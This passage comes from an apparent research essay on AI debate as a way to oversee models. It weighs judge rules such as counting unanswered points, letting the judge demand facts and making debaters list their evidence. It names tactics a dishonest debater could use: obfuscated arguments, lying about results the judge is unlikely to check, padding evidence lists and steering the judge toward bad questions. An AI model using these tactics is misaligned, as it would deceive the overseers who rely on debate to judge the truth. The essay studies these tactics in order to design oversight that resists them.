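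That game had one claim and one reply. A debater who makes eight points against an opponent with room to answer three wins five of them by default, however weak they are. An honest debater may also stay silent because it can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and the opponent finds the flaw in a flawed argument with probability q. Treating silence as a concession then gives a smaller squared error than ignoring it only if q is above 2/3. In the earlier example, where the opponent could check ten steps out of a hundred, q was 0.1, and a judge who applied the rule would be certain of an argument that had only a 53% chance of being sound.

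A designer can limit the damage by allowing no more points per turn than the opponent has room to answer, and by making a debater lose outright if the opponent refutes any of its points. The five-grade game relied heavily on the second measure, since a company caught lying handed the decision to its rival. The opponent must also have a turn to reply. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, study debates where one side argues first and the other has the right to respond before the listener decides. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' basic setup could not reply, so a rule that grants unanswered points would have given the critic every point it made.

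The debate experiments in the previous section don't show how well the rule works, because they varied who argued and how, but not how the judge treated unanswered points.

### Letting the judge demand a fact

A judge who can ask for a specific fact doesn't have to notice that it is missing from a long exchange, because she sees the debater refuse to provide it. She also chooses which facts to ask for, so she isn't limited to what the debater selects.

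The listener's choice of what to check matters, and so does whether the speaker can predict it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check at most one of two facts about a speaker's case. In their 2006 paper they explain that she often does best by choosing the fact at random, because the speaker then reveals more than she ends up checking. Suppose a debater lists ten test results and the judge can check one. If the debater knows which one, it can safely lie about the other nine. If the judge picks at random, she has a one in ten chance of catching the debater if it lies about one result, and a nine in ten chance if it lies about nine.

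The rule works only if the judge asks good questions, and a dishonest debater can suggest bad ones. In the ten-against-two debate, the false side could urge the judge to demand one result as striking as its accident reports. The honest side has only ordinary results, so it would have to admit that it has nothing that striking. Or the false side could ask for a sunlight test that nobody has run, and the honest side would seem to be hiding the result.

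Kovařík and Carey let their judge verify one feature per debate. They mention a judge who asks questions as a possible extension but don't analyze it. The people in Rahman and colleagues' study could question both the debaters and the single adviser, so the study can't show what the questions contributed. Outside AI debate, experimenters have run games based on Glazer and Rubinstein's models with human subjects. Verifiable evidence helped the receivers, but those who chose which claim to check did not earn significantly more than those whose senders chose.

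### Making debaters list their evidence

A judge can correct for selection only if she knows how much evidence each side had to choose from. In the ten-against-two debate, she might think after two rounds that both sides had plenty of evidence left. If each debater had to list its evidence at the start, she would know that the false side had run out and the true side had eight more results. She could count those results without hearing them and reach the right answer, 98%.

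A list is a claim that nothing is missing, and Milgrom admitted he had to assume buyers could check claims of that kind. Debate makes checking easier if both debaters are copies of one model, since each can compare the other's list with what it knows. Even so, a dishonest debater can pad its list with items that sound damaging, such as the recall that affected a different helmet, and leave the honest one to explain them away. It can also split one accident into three entries. If the honest debater forgets something minor, its opponent can accuse it of concealment. And a debater that has to list what it has found may avoid looking for evidence it doesn't want to list, much as Escudé's sender does.

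Two experiments on selected evidence suggest what a list should contain. Farina and colleagues' receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had and still guessed too high, while Enke's subjects got the average right once the screen showed a value for each missing number. So a list that gives the value of each item a debater is holding back may help the judge a lot, while a count alone may help little. Neither experiment involved a debate, and the experimenter supplied the information in both, so nobody had a chance to pad it.
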